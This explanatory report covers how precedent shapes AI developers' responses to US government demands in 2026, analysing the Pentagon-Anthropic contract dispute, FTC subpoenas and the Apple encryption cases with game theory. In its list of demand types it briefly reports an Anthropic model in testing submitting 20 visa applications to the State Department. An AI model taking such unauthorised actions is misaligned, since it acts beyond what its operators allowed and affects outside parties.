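# How precedent shapes AI companies' responses to government demands over deployed systems

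## What can a government demand of a deployed AI system, and what counts as a precedent?

Governments regulate AI companies and buy from them, and in both roles they make demands about models already in use. In 2026 the United States government sought the right to use one company's model for any lawful purpose, ordered the same company to cut off foreign nationals' access to two other models, and called for internal documents about safety incidents at two developers. Complying and refusing both have immediate downsides. The company's answer also shows the government and every other developer what to expect next time, so the company has reason to treat each answer as a precedent. Lawyers use that word more narrowly than negotiators do, and the difference affects how to interpret the 2026 disputes.

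A deployed system is an AI model already in use by customers, whether on the developer's servers or inside a customer's own network. The developer's usage policy and safeguards both limit what those customers can do with it. The usage policy consists of the contract terms that list the uses the developer does not allow. Safeguards are technical measures, such as refusal training and filters on requests, that limit what the model will do whatever the contract says.

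A government customer may run into limits built into an AI system or limits written into its contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes both kinds for Claude, Anthropic's model. The commercial version has special training, a system that detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, the monitoring system only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. The limits on military use exist only in the contract, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial model refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The company's later dispute with the Pentagon was about contract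 wording.

### Five kinds of demand

Sorted by what the government wants, demands over deployed systems come in five kinds:

- To permit a use. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War), instructed that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, whatever the usage policy says.
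- To forbid a use or change a model's behavior. In October 2026 a White House task force told AI companies to build safeguards against a repeat of recent incidents, among them 20 visa applications that an Anthropic model in testing had submitted to the State Department.
- To withdraw or restrict a model. In June 2026 an export control directive, an order against supplying a technology to foreign persons without a license, required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
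- To give access before release. A presidential executive order of June 2026 invites developers to let the government examine their models before the public launch.
- To hand over information. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, for documents about safety incidents.

Demands from one government can conflict, so a developer that always complied would still not know whether to loosen or tighten its model's limits. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on Claude, while the June directive arose from a worry that the limits were too weak. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, traces the directive to a possible method of bypassing the safeguards that restrict Fable 5 on certain cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic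 called the problem narrow.

### The form of a demand and the cost of refusing it

The legal cost of a refusal depends on the form in which the government asks.

A contract term binds no one until both sides have signed. A company that rejects a proposed term loses the business but breaks no law. The government may then buy from another vendor. Even the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which ruled for Anthropic, said the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor. Once the contract is signed, a company that refuses to perform is in breach and may owe damages.

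Refusing an informal request carries no legal penalty. The request's force comes from what officials might later do with their other powers. OpenAI's limited release of its model GPT-5.6 followed such a request.

It is sometimes hard to tell whether officials are making a request or giving an order. On October 9 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, the task force behind the demand for new safeguards, declared that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, and called the process "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) observed in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the task force did not make clear how it would enforce this or what the penalties would be. Its statement cites no statute, only a memorandum of understanding with the leading laboratories. A company that reported late would therefore break no law named in the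 statement, but it would displease two of the task force's co-chairs, the chair of the FTC and an under secretary at the Pentagon.

An agency issues an administrative order under a power granted by statute. The order is binding once it takes effect, and the statute usually sets penalties for disobeying it. Violating US export controls, for instance, can lead to fines and prison. A company that thinks an order is unlawful usually obeys it and sues, or asks a court to suspend it during the case. A company that complies at first may still win later, because the agency must stay within the powers the statute gives it.

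The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, a formal finding that buying from a supplier endangers national security, is also an administrative act, but an unusual one because it instructs the government's buyers and contractors. Anthropic has nothing to obey or refuse, and the designation penalizes it for how it answered an earlier demand.

Court orders are the most dangerous demands to defy, since a judge can hold the company in contempt and keep fining it until it complies. They are also the slowest to get, because the government must sue first and the company gets a hearing before it has to do anything. For example, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws on October 14, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

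A statute applies to every company it describes, whether or not an official has asked for anything, and its text sets the penalties. In practice, agencies apply many statutes to developers by issuing orders under them. The Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense, works this way.

Officials can combine these forms, as they did in the most contested episode of the year. On February 24 Hegseth told Anthropic that if it did not accept "all lawful uses" of Claude within three days, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model without restrictions. A company can normally refuse a contract term with few legal consequences, but Hegseth threatened to penalize Anthropic's refusal as if it had defied an order.

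### The FTC's subpoenas

The FTC began its inquiry into AI companies in the summer of 2026. The inquiry was public by September 30, when *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) linked it to scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. On October 14, the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena it uses to gather evidence before possible litigation. A spokesperson confirmed the demands to reporters, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

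Each demand ran to more than 50 pages. Citing a person familiar with the inquiry, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency asked for documents on security incidents and safeguarding practices, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The request for marketing materials follows from the FTC's legal authority, which covers unfair or deceptive practices but includes no general power over AI safety. A deception case compares what a company told its customers with what was true.

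On October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, the same day the company was pitching its initial public offering to investors. A spokesperson told Curi (2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*) that people at other AI companies had also received such demands, but the agency did not name them. Anthropic had warned in its securities filing that it would probably remain the subject of disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi took the focus on Anthropic as apparent confirmation. That reading is open to doubt because the other recipients are unknown and OpenAI had received the same document demand as Anthropic.

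A civil investigative demand falls legally between an administrative order and a court order. The FTC issues it on its own authority, and the recipient can ask the agency to narrow or withdraw it. The FTC cannot fine a company for not answering. It has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and the company risks contempt only if it then defies the court. Outright refusal therefore gains a company little beyond delay, and most of the bargaining is over scope. Still, the documents a company hands over may support a later demand of a different kind. Anthropic said that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and to changes in the design of its models.

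### Legal precedent and practical precedent

A legal precedent is a court ruling that binds or persuades later courts. Which courts it binds depends on the rank of the court that made it. In the US federal system, district courts hear most cases first, courts of appeals review their decisions, and the Supreme Court is above both. A district court's ruling binds the parties to the case but no other judge, even in the same courthouse, though other judges may follow it if they find its reasoning persuasive. A published ruling by a three-judge panel of a court of appeals binds later panels of that court and every district court in its territory, called a circuit, until the full court or the Supreme Court overrules it or Congress changes the law. Courts in other circuits may disagree with it.

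The Pentagon relied on two statutes in its dispute with Anthropic, and Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each in a different court. Anthropic won in a California district court on the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 but lost in the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit on the one under 41 U.S.C. § 4713.

The loss matters much more as precedent, and not only because of the court's rank. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique from a computer industry association that had backed Anthropic in court, points out that the law containing § 4713 gives the D.C. Circuit exclusive jurisdiction. Contractors therefore cannot seek a better reading of § 4713 from another circuit, as they normally could with a statute, so the panel's reading in effect covers the whole country. Under that reading, a supplier can be a supply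 chain risk without any hostile intent, and CCIA fears that the Pentagon could now treat the open enforcement of ordinary license terms as grounds for exclusion.

The panel's decision may not be final. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, still listed the appeal as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a prediction.

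A practical precedent is an earlier concession, refusal or penalty that changes what governments and companies expect next time, whether or not a court has ruled. It isn't binding, but people use it when they bargain. Hegseth used the silence of Anthropic's competitors this way at the February 24 meeting, before any court had ruled, when he told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised the same concerns.

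Penalties can serve the same purpose. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that officials had acted because they wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic. The audience for that example included every other supplier due to receive the "any lawful use" clause.

This is why a dispute that ends without a ruling can still change behavior. Many end that way because the company complies, the parties settle, or the government drops the demand. The June directive is the clearest case from 2026. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, the government later lifted the controls, and the legal basis of the directive remains untested. Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model and told companies to prepare for similar action against others. The firm advised them to find out which of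 their systems call which model and which of their staff are foreign nationals. Companies that took this advice changed their practice because of one order to one developer. The next developer to receive such a directive can still argue that it is unlawful, but it will know that the government has done this once and that Anthropic obeyed.

Practical precedents are harder to interpret than rulings because nobody has to give reasons for them. A developer may have accepted a clause because it needed the money, or because it thought the clause meant little. Penalties can also soften. On March 4, a day after the date on the designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. In April, White House officials were discussing with the company how to work together on its new Mythos model. A competitor assessing the likely penalty for refusal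 would quite possibly have expected a lighter one at the end of April than at the end of February.

### Timeline of the US disputes in 2026

- January 9: Hegseth orders the "any lawful use" clause into the Pentagon's AI contracts.
- February 24: Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept it.
- February 26: Anthropic publicly refuses.
- February 27: President Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announces the supply chain risk designation.
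- March 4: Anthropic receives the formal designation, dated March 3.
- March 9: Anthropic sues in California and petitions the D.C. Circuit.
- Later in March: the California court blocks the government's measures for the time being.
- April 8: the D.C. Circuit declines to suspend the § 4713 designation while it hears the case.
- June: an executive order sets up voluntary pre-release review.
- June 12: Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the export control directive.
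- July 1: Anthropic restores both models.
- August 27: the California court rules for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.
- September 25: the D.C. Circuit upholds the § 4713 designation by two votes to one.
- October 9: the White House task force declares incident reporting "not optional".
- October 13: Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case.
- October 14: the FTC subpoenas Anthropic and OpenAI, and state attorneys general sue OpenAI.
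- October 26: the FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives.

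## Why would a company accept a large loss now to avoid a small concession?

A company that expects a government to make only one demand should usually comply, since refusing may mean losing contracts or paying legal fees, while complying costs very little. If it expects more demands, refusing can be worth the loss because it avoids a bad practical precedent. Lawyers and economists worked out this reasoning decades ago, using insurers and chain stores as examples.

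### Playing for the rule

Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, divided the parties to lawsuits into one-shotters, who go to court only occasionally, and repeat players, who fight many similar cases. An injured driver is a one-shotter, and the insurance company on the other side is a repeat player. The driver wants the money, while the insurer also cares about the rule the court lays down, because that rule will apply to its future cases. Galanter therefore expects a repeat player to give up money in one case in return for a better rule in later ones.

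By the same logic, a repeat player should settle cases likely to produce a bad rule and fight or appeal those likely to produce a good one. Over time, precedent would favor repeat players. Galanter assumed that a settlement sets no precedent, but added in a footnote that this is less true where claimants' lawyers share information, as they did in car accident cases. The few leading AI developers can follow each other's disputes in the press, so settlements in those disputes can probably set precedents too.

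Repeat players also have what Galanter calls a "bargaining reputation". *Do the Haves Still Come Out Ahead*, a later article summarizing his argument, points out that giving in too easily in one case may affect the demands in the next.

An AI company only partly fits Galanter's ideal of a repeat player, which has little at stake in any one case and so can accept losing some of them badly. A developer that might lose all its federal business over one contract clause has a lot at stake in that dispute. The government is much closer to the ideal.

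### Why a reputation for refusing can pay

*The chain store paradox* (Selten, 1978) gives the classic reason to doubt that fighting one opponent would deter another. In its example, a chain store has branches in 20 towns, and in each town in turn a local rival decides whether to open a shop. If the rival enters, the chain can share the market or start a price war that costs them both money. The common-sense strategy is to fight the first few rivals to scare off the rest.

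In town 20, the last town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it will share the market, and the rival there knows this. A price war in town 19 therefore deters no one, and the chain should share there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to town 1, so the chain never fights. If we replace the rivals with a government and the chain with a developer, no refusal would ever prevent a later demand. Selten called the gap between this result and plausible behavior "disturbing" and thought that a theory of limited rationality would have to explain it.

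Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, found a simpler explanation. They kept the players fully rational but made the rivals slightly unsure whether the chain was "strong", meaning that it does better by fighting than by sharing. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight early on, because fighting keeps rivals unsure, whereas sharing even once proves that the chain is not strong. In one of their examples, the rivals put the chance of a strong chain at one in ten, and a rival enters only if it thinks the chain is more likely to share than to fight. Every rival then stays out until three towns remain. With 20 towns, an ordinary chain, which would lose money on every price war, keeps 17 markets to itself without fighting.

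*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) finds the same pattern when potential entrants have a different doubt, whether the chain simply fights out of habit. The paper also shows that a reputation is worth more when more encounters lie ahead and when the firm cares more about future profits.

A refusal deters further demands only if officials are unsure of the developer's motives. If they think the developer might be refusing on principle, it can gain by refusing even if it has no such principle. An outsider can't tell from the refusal whether the developer is acting on principle.

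A company also needs to decide where to refuse. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that some limits are much easier to hold than others because both sides can recognize them without discussion. For example, a retreating army may be expected to make its stand at a river, since any line behind it looks as arbitrary as the next. He also gave the example of poison gas in the Second World War, quoted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*. "No gas" was "simple and unambiguous", while "some gas" would have raised questions of how much, where and against whom. Schelling conceded that some intermediate limits might have made sense.

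A company might fight over a concession that looks trivial because, if its limit is "never", the first exception removes the only limit that is obvious to everyone. If its usage policy instead permits a use "in exceptional cases", the company has to argue about whether each case qualifies. The drawback of an absolute limit is that it also forbids harmless exceptions.

### A simple rule for refusing

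These ideas fit into one inequality. Let L be the cost of refusing now and c the cost of complying now. Suppose complying raises the probability of a further demand in each later year by Δp, and each such demand would cost the company k. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of one dollar a year from now.

The expected extra cost of having complied is then Δp · k in every later year. In today's money, that is Δp · k · (δ + δ² + δ³ + …), and the sum in brackets equals δ/(1 − δ). The company should refuse when:

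L − c < Δp · k · δ/(1 − δ)

Refusing breaks even when the extra loss from refusing today equals what it saves later. Milgrom and Roberts use a similar boundary, the point at which a firm facing endless encounters is indifferent between fighting and giving in. Selten's argument works backward from the last demand, so it also can't start when no demand is known to be the last.

In an invented example, L = $200 million, c = $20 million, k = $50 million and δ = 0.9. Refusing costs $180 million more today than complying. If complying raises the yearly probability of a new demand by 0.5, the right side is 0.5 × $50 million × 9 = $225 million, so the company should refuse. If it raises the probability by only 0.3, the right side is $135 million, so the company should comply. The two choices cost the same when the increase is 0.4.

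The table adds each option's costs together and changes one thing at a time. Unless a row gives another value, Δp is 0.5.

| Situation (all figures invented) | Cost of refusing | Cost of complying | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 200 | 245 | Refuse |
| Δp is 0.3 | 200 | 155 | Comply |
| Later demands cost 100 a year | 200 | 470 | Refuse |
| δ is 0.8 | 200 | 120 | Comply |
| Rivals supply the same thing, so Δp is 0.2 | 200 | 110 | Comply |
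| Refusal is illegal and adds a penalty of 100 | 300 | 245 | Comply |
| 25 percent chance of losing in court | 261 | 245 | Comply |
| Public objection cuts Δp to 0.3 | 200 | 155 | Comply and object |

Refusing a demand protects a company only if the refusal changes what the government does next. If rivals accept the same term, it becomes standard, and officials will ask for it again even if this company refused. Rivals can also help a company that refuses, if the government buys from them instead and leaves the company alone.

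A legal duty to obey makes refusing more damaging to a company. It probably also lowers Δp, since officials learn little about a company's resolve when it obeys an order that any company would obey. A developer could therefore refuse a contract term and obey a binding order in the same year without being inconsistent, as Anthropic did in 2026.

A court case adds the risk that a company will bear the cost of the fight, lose, and have to comply anyway. In the starting case, refusal stops being worthwhile once the chance of losing exceeds about 18 percent. If a defeat would also create a legal precedent that raised the yearly probability of new demands by 0.7 instead of 0.5, the limit falls to about 13 percent. This is Galanter's reason for settling weak cases. A victory could also make new demands less likely than they were at the start, which would favor refusal, but the table ignores this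 effect.

Complying while objecting in public is attractive if it works, because the company makes only the small concession and still discourages the next demand. But objecting takes little effort, and in the models of reputation, rivals judge the chain store by what it does. A company that complies and sues objects more convincingly, because a lawsuit takes money and effort.

### The government makes the same calculation

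Officials can use the same inequality. For them, L is the loss from pressing the demand, c the loss from letting this company refuse, and k the yearly loss from later refusals. A government deals with many suppliers, and one successful refusal may encourage any of them to refuse too, so k can be large even when c is small.

The US government also chooses its cases much as Galanter would expect. He cites a study of the Solicitor General, who controls the federal government's appeals to the Supreme Court. That office appealed about a tenth of the defeats it could have, while the government's opponents appealed nearly half of theirs.

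When both sides have a reputation to protect, they can lose much more in a fight than the thing they are fighting over is worth. Kreps and Wilson studied this in a second model, in which the chain and a single persistent rival are each unsure about the other. Both may keep up a price war, hoping the other will give in, even if short-run losses for each are almost certain from the start.

### Apple and the FBI

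Apple's dispute with the FBI in 2016 is the best-known case in which a technology company gave precedent as its reason for refusing a government demand. The US Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018) reports that the FBI seized an iPhone belonging to one of the suspects in a December 2015 terrorist attack that killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Investigators could not guess the passcode without risking the data, because the phone could erase itself after ten failed attempts. On February 16, 2016, prosecutors obtained a court order requiring Apple to help.

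The order relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue the orders they need to do their work. It would have required Apple to write a version of its operating system without the security features that were blocking the FBI.

In *A Message to Our Customers* (2016), Apple warned that the software, once it existed, could open any number of phones. It was also worried about the legal precedent. If the 1789 act stretched this far, Apple wrote, the government could next demand software to intercept messages or turn on a phone's camera. In terms of the inequality, Apple was arguing that both Δp and k were high. Its lawyers told the court that this was "not a case about one isolated iPhone", according to Good Morning America's *Apple Files to Vacate Court Order in San Bernardino iPhone Case* (2016).

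Apple's own history made the argument harder to make. *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc. to Assist* (Orenstein, 2016) is a federal magistrate judge's ruling in New York about the iPhone of a man charged with drug trafficking. It notes that Apple had already helped the government get past passcodes at least 70 times, and that prosecutors cited this compliance as a reason to grant another order.

A calculation about precedent does not seem to have caused Apple's change of course. In October 2015, Judge Orenstein declined to grant the order without hearing from the company. Apple at first discussed only whether unlocking the phone was feasible and burdensome, and the judge had to ask for its view of the law. Over the following months, Apple objected to every similar order it received. By late February 2016, a dozen such cases were pending.

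Both sides then behaved like repeat players. The New York defendant pleaded guilty in October 2015, so the government no longer needed the phone as evidence for his trial. Prosecutors did not withdraw their request, saying they were still investigating the wider conspiracy. Apple could have argued that the case was over, but it urged the judge to decide because the same question would keep coming up.

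On February 29 Orenstein ruled for Apple. Congress had considered giving the government this kind of power and had not done so, and the judge reasoned that a court could not grant it through the All Writs Act. To test the limits of the government's theory, Orenstein asked whether it would let a court force a drug company to supply drugs for executions against its conscience. Prosecutors replied that it would depend on the law and facts of such a case. The judge treated the lack of a clear limit as a reason to reject their position.

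The judge also weighed the combined burden of all the requests Apple could expect, because considering the burden one phone at a time might keep later courts from considering the total. The ruling did not bind the California court, and the government appealed on March 7, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

The California case ended before the judge ruled on either side's motion. On March 20 an outside vendor showed FBI leaders a way into the San Bernardino phone, and prosecutors told the court the next day. A week later they reported that the FBI had the data and no longer needed Apple's help. Apple therefore never had to choose between obeying a final order and being held in contempt.

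EFF (2018), a digital rights group, had long suspected that the FBI wanted the precedent rather than the data, and said the inspector general's report supported its view. The report has some evidence for this. The head of one FBI technical unit began asking vendors for help only after a meeting on February 11, although he knew that one of them was almost 90 percent of the way to a solution. He also recalled that the head of another unit "was definitely not happy" when the case against Apple could no longer go forward.

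But that is one official's account of a colleague's mood, and the first unit chief blamed the delay on a long-standing policy against using national security tools in criminal cases. The inspector general found no evidence that the FBI had been able to open the phone when its director told Congress it could not. Prosecutors also dropped the case within days of learning that they might not need it. Some officials probably wanted a ruling, but the department as a whole did not put that ahead of getting the data.

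Apple's refusal fits the inequality, though this is an easy test. Apple could fight the order in court before facing any penalty, so it had fairly little to lose by refusing, and it expected many more requests.

### Apple and the United Kingdom

Apple's dispute with the British government is a harder test because it began with a binding order. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the Home Secretary issue a technical capability notice, a secret order that can require a company to keep the ability to hand over users' data. Apple received one in January 2025 concerning Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud feature that keeps the encryption keys on users' devices, so Apple cannot read the data even with a warrant.

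Apple withdrew the feature for British users rather than build the access or openly defy the order, and said it would never build a "back door" (Index on Censorship, 2025). It also challenged the government before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears such cases. Martin (2026) wrote in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that Apple appeared to have "effectively complied". That is true for British users, whose iCloud data Apple can now read, but it may not be true of the whole order, because a court filing described a demand that reached customers anywhere in the world, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

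The inequality leaves out the option of withdrawing a product. Apple withdrew an encryption feature from Britain and so avoided building a backdoor, the concession it most wanted to avoid, but its British customers lost the protection. Other governments could also see that a secret order had been enough to remove the feature from an entire country.

American pressure shaped what happened next more than Apple's reputation did. The three judges who heard the tribunal case collected the public record (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). In July 2025 the *Financial Times* quoted a British official saying the Home Office would have to back down because the US vice president was annoyed. In August the US Director of National Intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October the newspaper reported that Britain had issued a new order in September, and that Washington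 was no longer pressing Britain to back down.

The new order reportedly covered only British users (EFF, 2025). If these reports are right, Britain backed down when a more powerful government objected, then made a smaller demand once the objection faded. Apple's position hardly changed during that time.

The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. On November 19, 2026, the judges confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, rejecting the government's argument that even confirming this would harm national security. They did not decide whether the notice was lawful. The parties are preparing for a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

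The government's reply to the November judgment also disputes Apple's whole approach. Martin quotes a spokesperson as saying that a judge can already authorize entry to a suspect's home and that online data should be no different. The spokesperson said Apple had helped the police for years and the notice only required it to remain able to do so. On this view, Apple, not the government, was trying to set a precedent, by putting data beyond the reach of a lawful warrant. Such decisions should be made by elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies".

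### Do companies exaggerate the danger?

The weak point of the argument is Δp. In the worked example, the right choice changes when Δp is 0.4, but no company can tell whether the true value is 0.3 or 0.5 because it never finds out what would have happened if it had chosen differently. A company that already dislikes a demand can easily persuade itself that Δp is high.

The theory may also encourage people to exaggerate the effect of giving in once. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a single concession permanently convinces every later rival that the chain store is weak, an assumption they admit is "somewhat arbitrary". Officials usually know more than these rivals do about why a company complied. The evidence from Apple is mixed. Prosecutors did use its 70 acts of compliance against it, but Apple could still change its mind, and it won in New York when it did.

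A refusal can also be misread. Lawyers, Guns & Money (2005), a political blog, criticized Schelling for assuming that a threatened government will understand the message as intended. People in a government have different interests, and the same act may strengthen some and weaken others. A developer's refusal might persuade a contracting officer to ask for less next time but lead a minister to punish the company to deter others.

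Scholars also disagree about how much repeat playing matters. *A Classic at 25* (1999), a commentary on work that Galanter inspired, said that no one had yet shown it to be important in litigation. *The Two Motifs of Why the Haves Come Out Ahead* answered such doubts by citing a large body of research in which repeat players did better. But much of that research compared organizations with individuals, and organizations also tend to have more money and better lawyers. Galanter warned that only a small fraction of litigation involves any disagreement about the rules, and that employees sometimes fight a case to protect their own careers.

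Another objection is that companies talk about precedent because it sounds better than their real motives. The Justice Department told Judge Orenstein that Apple was worried about public relations. He saw no reason why a company that depends on its customers' goodwill shouldn't worry about that, and thought Apple's position reflected both its commercial interest and its leaders' views on policy. Apple had also been objecting to unlocking orders for months before it published its letter to customers, so its resistance was more than a publicity campaign.

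The inequality accounts for commercial motives, since lost customers are part of the cost of complying. It doesn't account for moral objections, because a company that thinks an act is wrong will refuse even if it is sure that nobody will ever ask again. A credible promise of "just this once" ought therefore to show which motive a company has. In 2016 the government suggested that Apple's software would be for one phone only. Apple answered that there was no way to guarantee this, which a company with either motive could have said.

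## Why did Anthropic refuse the Pentagon's terms?

In 2016 the US government told Apple that it wanted help with one phone. The Pentagon asked Anthropic for much more, wanting standing permission to use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic refused in February 2026 and explained why in public statements and court filings, so readers can check how much a fear of precedent influenced the decision.

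### The negotiations

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Klepper, O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported in *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use company's AI tech* that Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI received contracts of the same size. Of the four, only Anthropic had approval to work on the military's classified networks, where it worked with partners such as the software firm Palantir.

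Anthropic's usage policy was already looser for military customers than for commercial ones. It let them use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, for example. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had not seen these limits as a security risk. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while the limits were in force, after 18 months of vetting.

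The disagreement began in fall 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" by the department, its contractors and their subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

From December 4 to March 4, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. The tone was respectful. In January Amodei wrote that Anthropic based the proposed limits on its knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing the military's expertise. He repeatedly offered to help remove Claude from the Pentagon's systems if it preferred another vendor.

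A meeting on December 4 shows why compromise was hard. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but Michael later described it as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, said under oath that the company never wanted such a role and had offered contract wording that disclaimed any right to veto lawful operations. An absolute limit would have removed the need for such calls, but it would also have given the Pentagon less flexibility.

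Hegseth's January 9 memorandum then made the Pentagon's position a rule for every vendor. Its passage on responsible AI was headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In a speech that month, Hegseth said he was shrugging off any AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

In January, Amodei also published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against AI abuses by democracies. In February, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reported a senior administration official's claim that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir whether the military used Claude in its raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The official took the question as a hint of disapproval. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, or with its partners beyond routine technical matters. According to the court record, which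 seems to describe the same episode, Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use.

### The ultimatum and the refusal

A person familiar with the February 24 meeting told Klepper and colleagues that it was cordial. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then set the deadline and threatened to use either the Defense Production Act or the designation, which would shut Anthropic out of work with the Pentagon, its partners and every other agency.

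Amodei answered two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He called the threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to security. They made more sense as bargaining tactics, since carrying out either one would leave Anthropic worse off. Amodei wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's request.

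At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

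The letter Anthropic received on March 4 was much narrower. Under § 3252, it excluded the company from supplying national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei told customers that the vast majority of them were unaffected. He also apologized for the tone of a leaked internal post in which he had attacked the Pentagon and OpenAI. Courts have since disagreed about whether the designations were lawful.

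### What Anthropic gave as its reasons

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because of reliability. Amodei wrote that today's leading models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets on their own, and that the company would not knowingly supply a product that endangered soldiers and civilians. The limit was for the time being, and he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

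Anthropic objected to mass surveillance on the grounds of rights. Amodei gave the example that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but a capable model could combine them into a picture of each person's life, for the whole population. Since buying the records is legal, a promise to use Claude only for lawful purposes would not have met this objection. Anthropic also worried, on technical grounds, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

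Anthropic also refused because, it told the court, giving up the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), published the day after the refusal, gives two reasons for keeping the exceptions, the reliability of the models and the rights of Americans. It cites precedent as an objection to the penalty, not as a reason for keeping the exceptions. The company wrote that the designation would "set a dangerous precedent for any American company that negotiates with the government".

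Anthropic and its supporters have since argued many times that the penalty threatens other contractors too. In its California lawsuit, the company said the principles at stake affect every federal contractor whose views the government dislikes (Metz, 2026, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). After the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation, 17 former officials from both parties warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*).

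### How much of the refusal does precedent explain?

Anthropic objected to what the "any lawful use" clause itself would allow. Fear of setting a precedent probably played little part. A company worries about precedent when a small concession may lead to larger ones, but this clause was already about as large a permission as the Pentagon could ask for. Accepting it would have left almost no limits in the usage policy for officials to demand that the company drop later.

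Anthropic's concessions also suggest that it cared about particular uses, since a company anxious about looking weak would have hesitated to drop most of its restrictions. It may instead have been falling back to limits that everyone could recognize, as Schelling might have advised, but that explanation fits the surveillance limit better than the weapons limit, which was to last only until the models improved. If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, Anthropic was also ready to consider exceptions, which would have made its limits less clear.

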